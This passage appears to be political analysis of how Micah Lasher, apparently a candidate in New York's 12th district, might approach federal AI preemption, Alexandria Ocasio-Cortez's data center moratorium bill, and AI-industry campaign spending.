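The Senate has already rejected one broad proposal to preempt state AI laws, by 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*. In the same article, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets," because states keep passing different laws. The Senate vote is a weaker guide to how a narrower bill would fare, especially one that offered new federal protections in return.

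Such a bill could be awkward for Lasher because it might combine chatbot safety rules he wanted with a limit on how strict state laws could be, which he did not want. The White House and Blackburn both put child safety first in their arguments, and he has promised to protect "our kids." He could press for an amendment to remove the limit, but House leaders largely control which amendments reach a vote. His record in Albany suggests he would prefer a federal minimum that states could exceed.

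### Ocasio-Cortez's data center bill

Lasher supports a data center moratorium, his firmest position on a current AI dispute, but that does not show how he would vote on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill. Unlike New York's one-year moratorium, her nationwide pause would last until Congress passed an AI safety law.

The pause would continue with no fixed end if Trump vetoed the safety law or the Senate failed to pass it. Supporters may want that pressure on Congress, but a member who only wanted time to protect the power grid and set fair electricity rates could reasonably refuse to support the pause.

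In September, Johnson told reporters that the United States would lose its edge over China if it halted AI development. Ocasio-Cortez's bill would instead pause data center construction. Companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have, but a long pause would slow them down by limiting their computing power. Johnson's argument would therefore apply to her bill to some extent, and more so the longer the pause lasted.

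Lasher's other promises give him reasons both for and against restricting these facilities. In his platform, he called for rapid cuts in carbon emissions, and the facilities use a lot of electricity. But he also promised to co-sponsor the PRO Act, which would make it easier to join a union, and construction unions had opposed New York's moratorium. He could support a shorter national pause or a version of Bores's plan to trade faster permits for clean power.

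### AI money after the election

Lasher's promise to refuse corporate PAC money would rule out donations from an AI company's PAC. It would not cover personal donations from the company's employees, and it cannot prevent a super PAC from advertising for or against him.

He also promised to fight to pass the For the People Act, a voting rights bill that would tighten the rules on "dark money." Such disclosure rules could affect both sides of the fight over Bores, since each has a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret.

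Micah Lasher's campaign also said that he "literally wrote legislation" to stop outside super PAC spending. That was a state bill, and a state law could not stop super PACs from spending on congressional races. The AI groups will be free to spend in NY-12 again when he runs for reelection in 2028.
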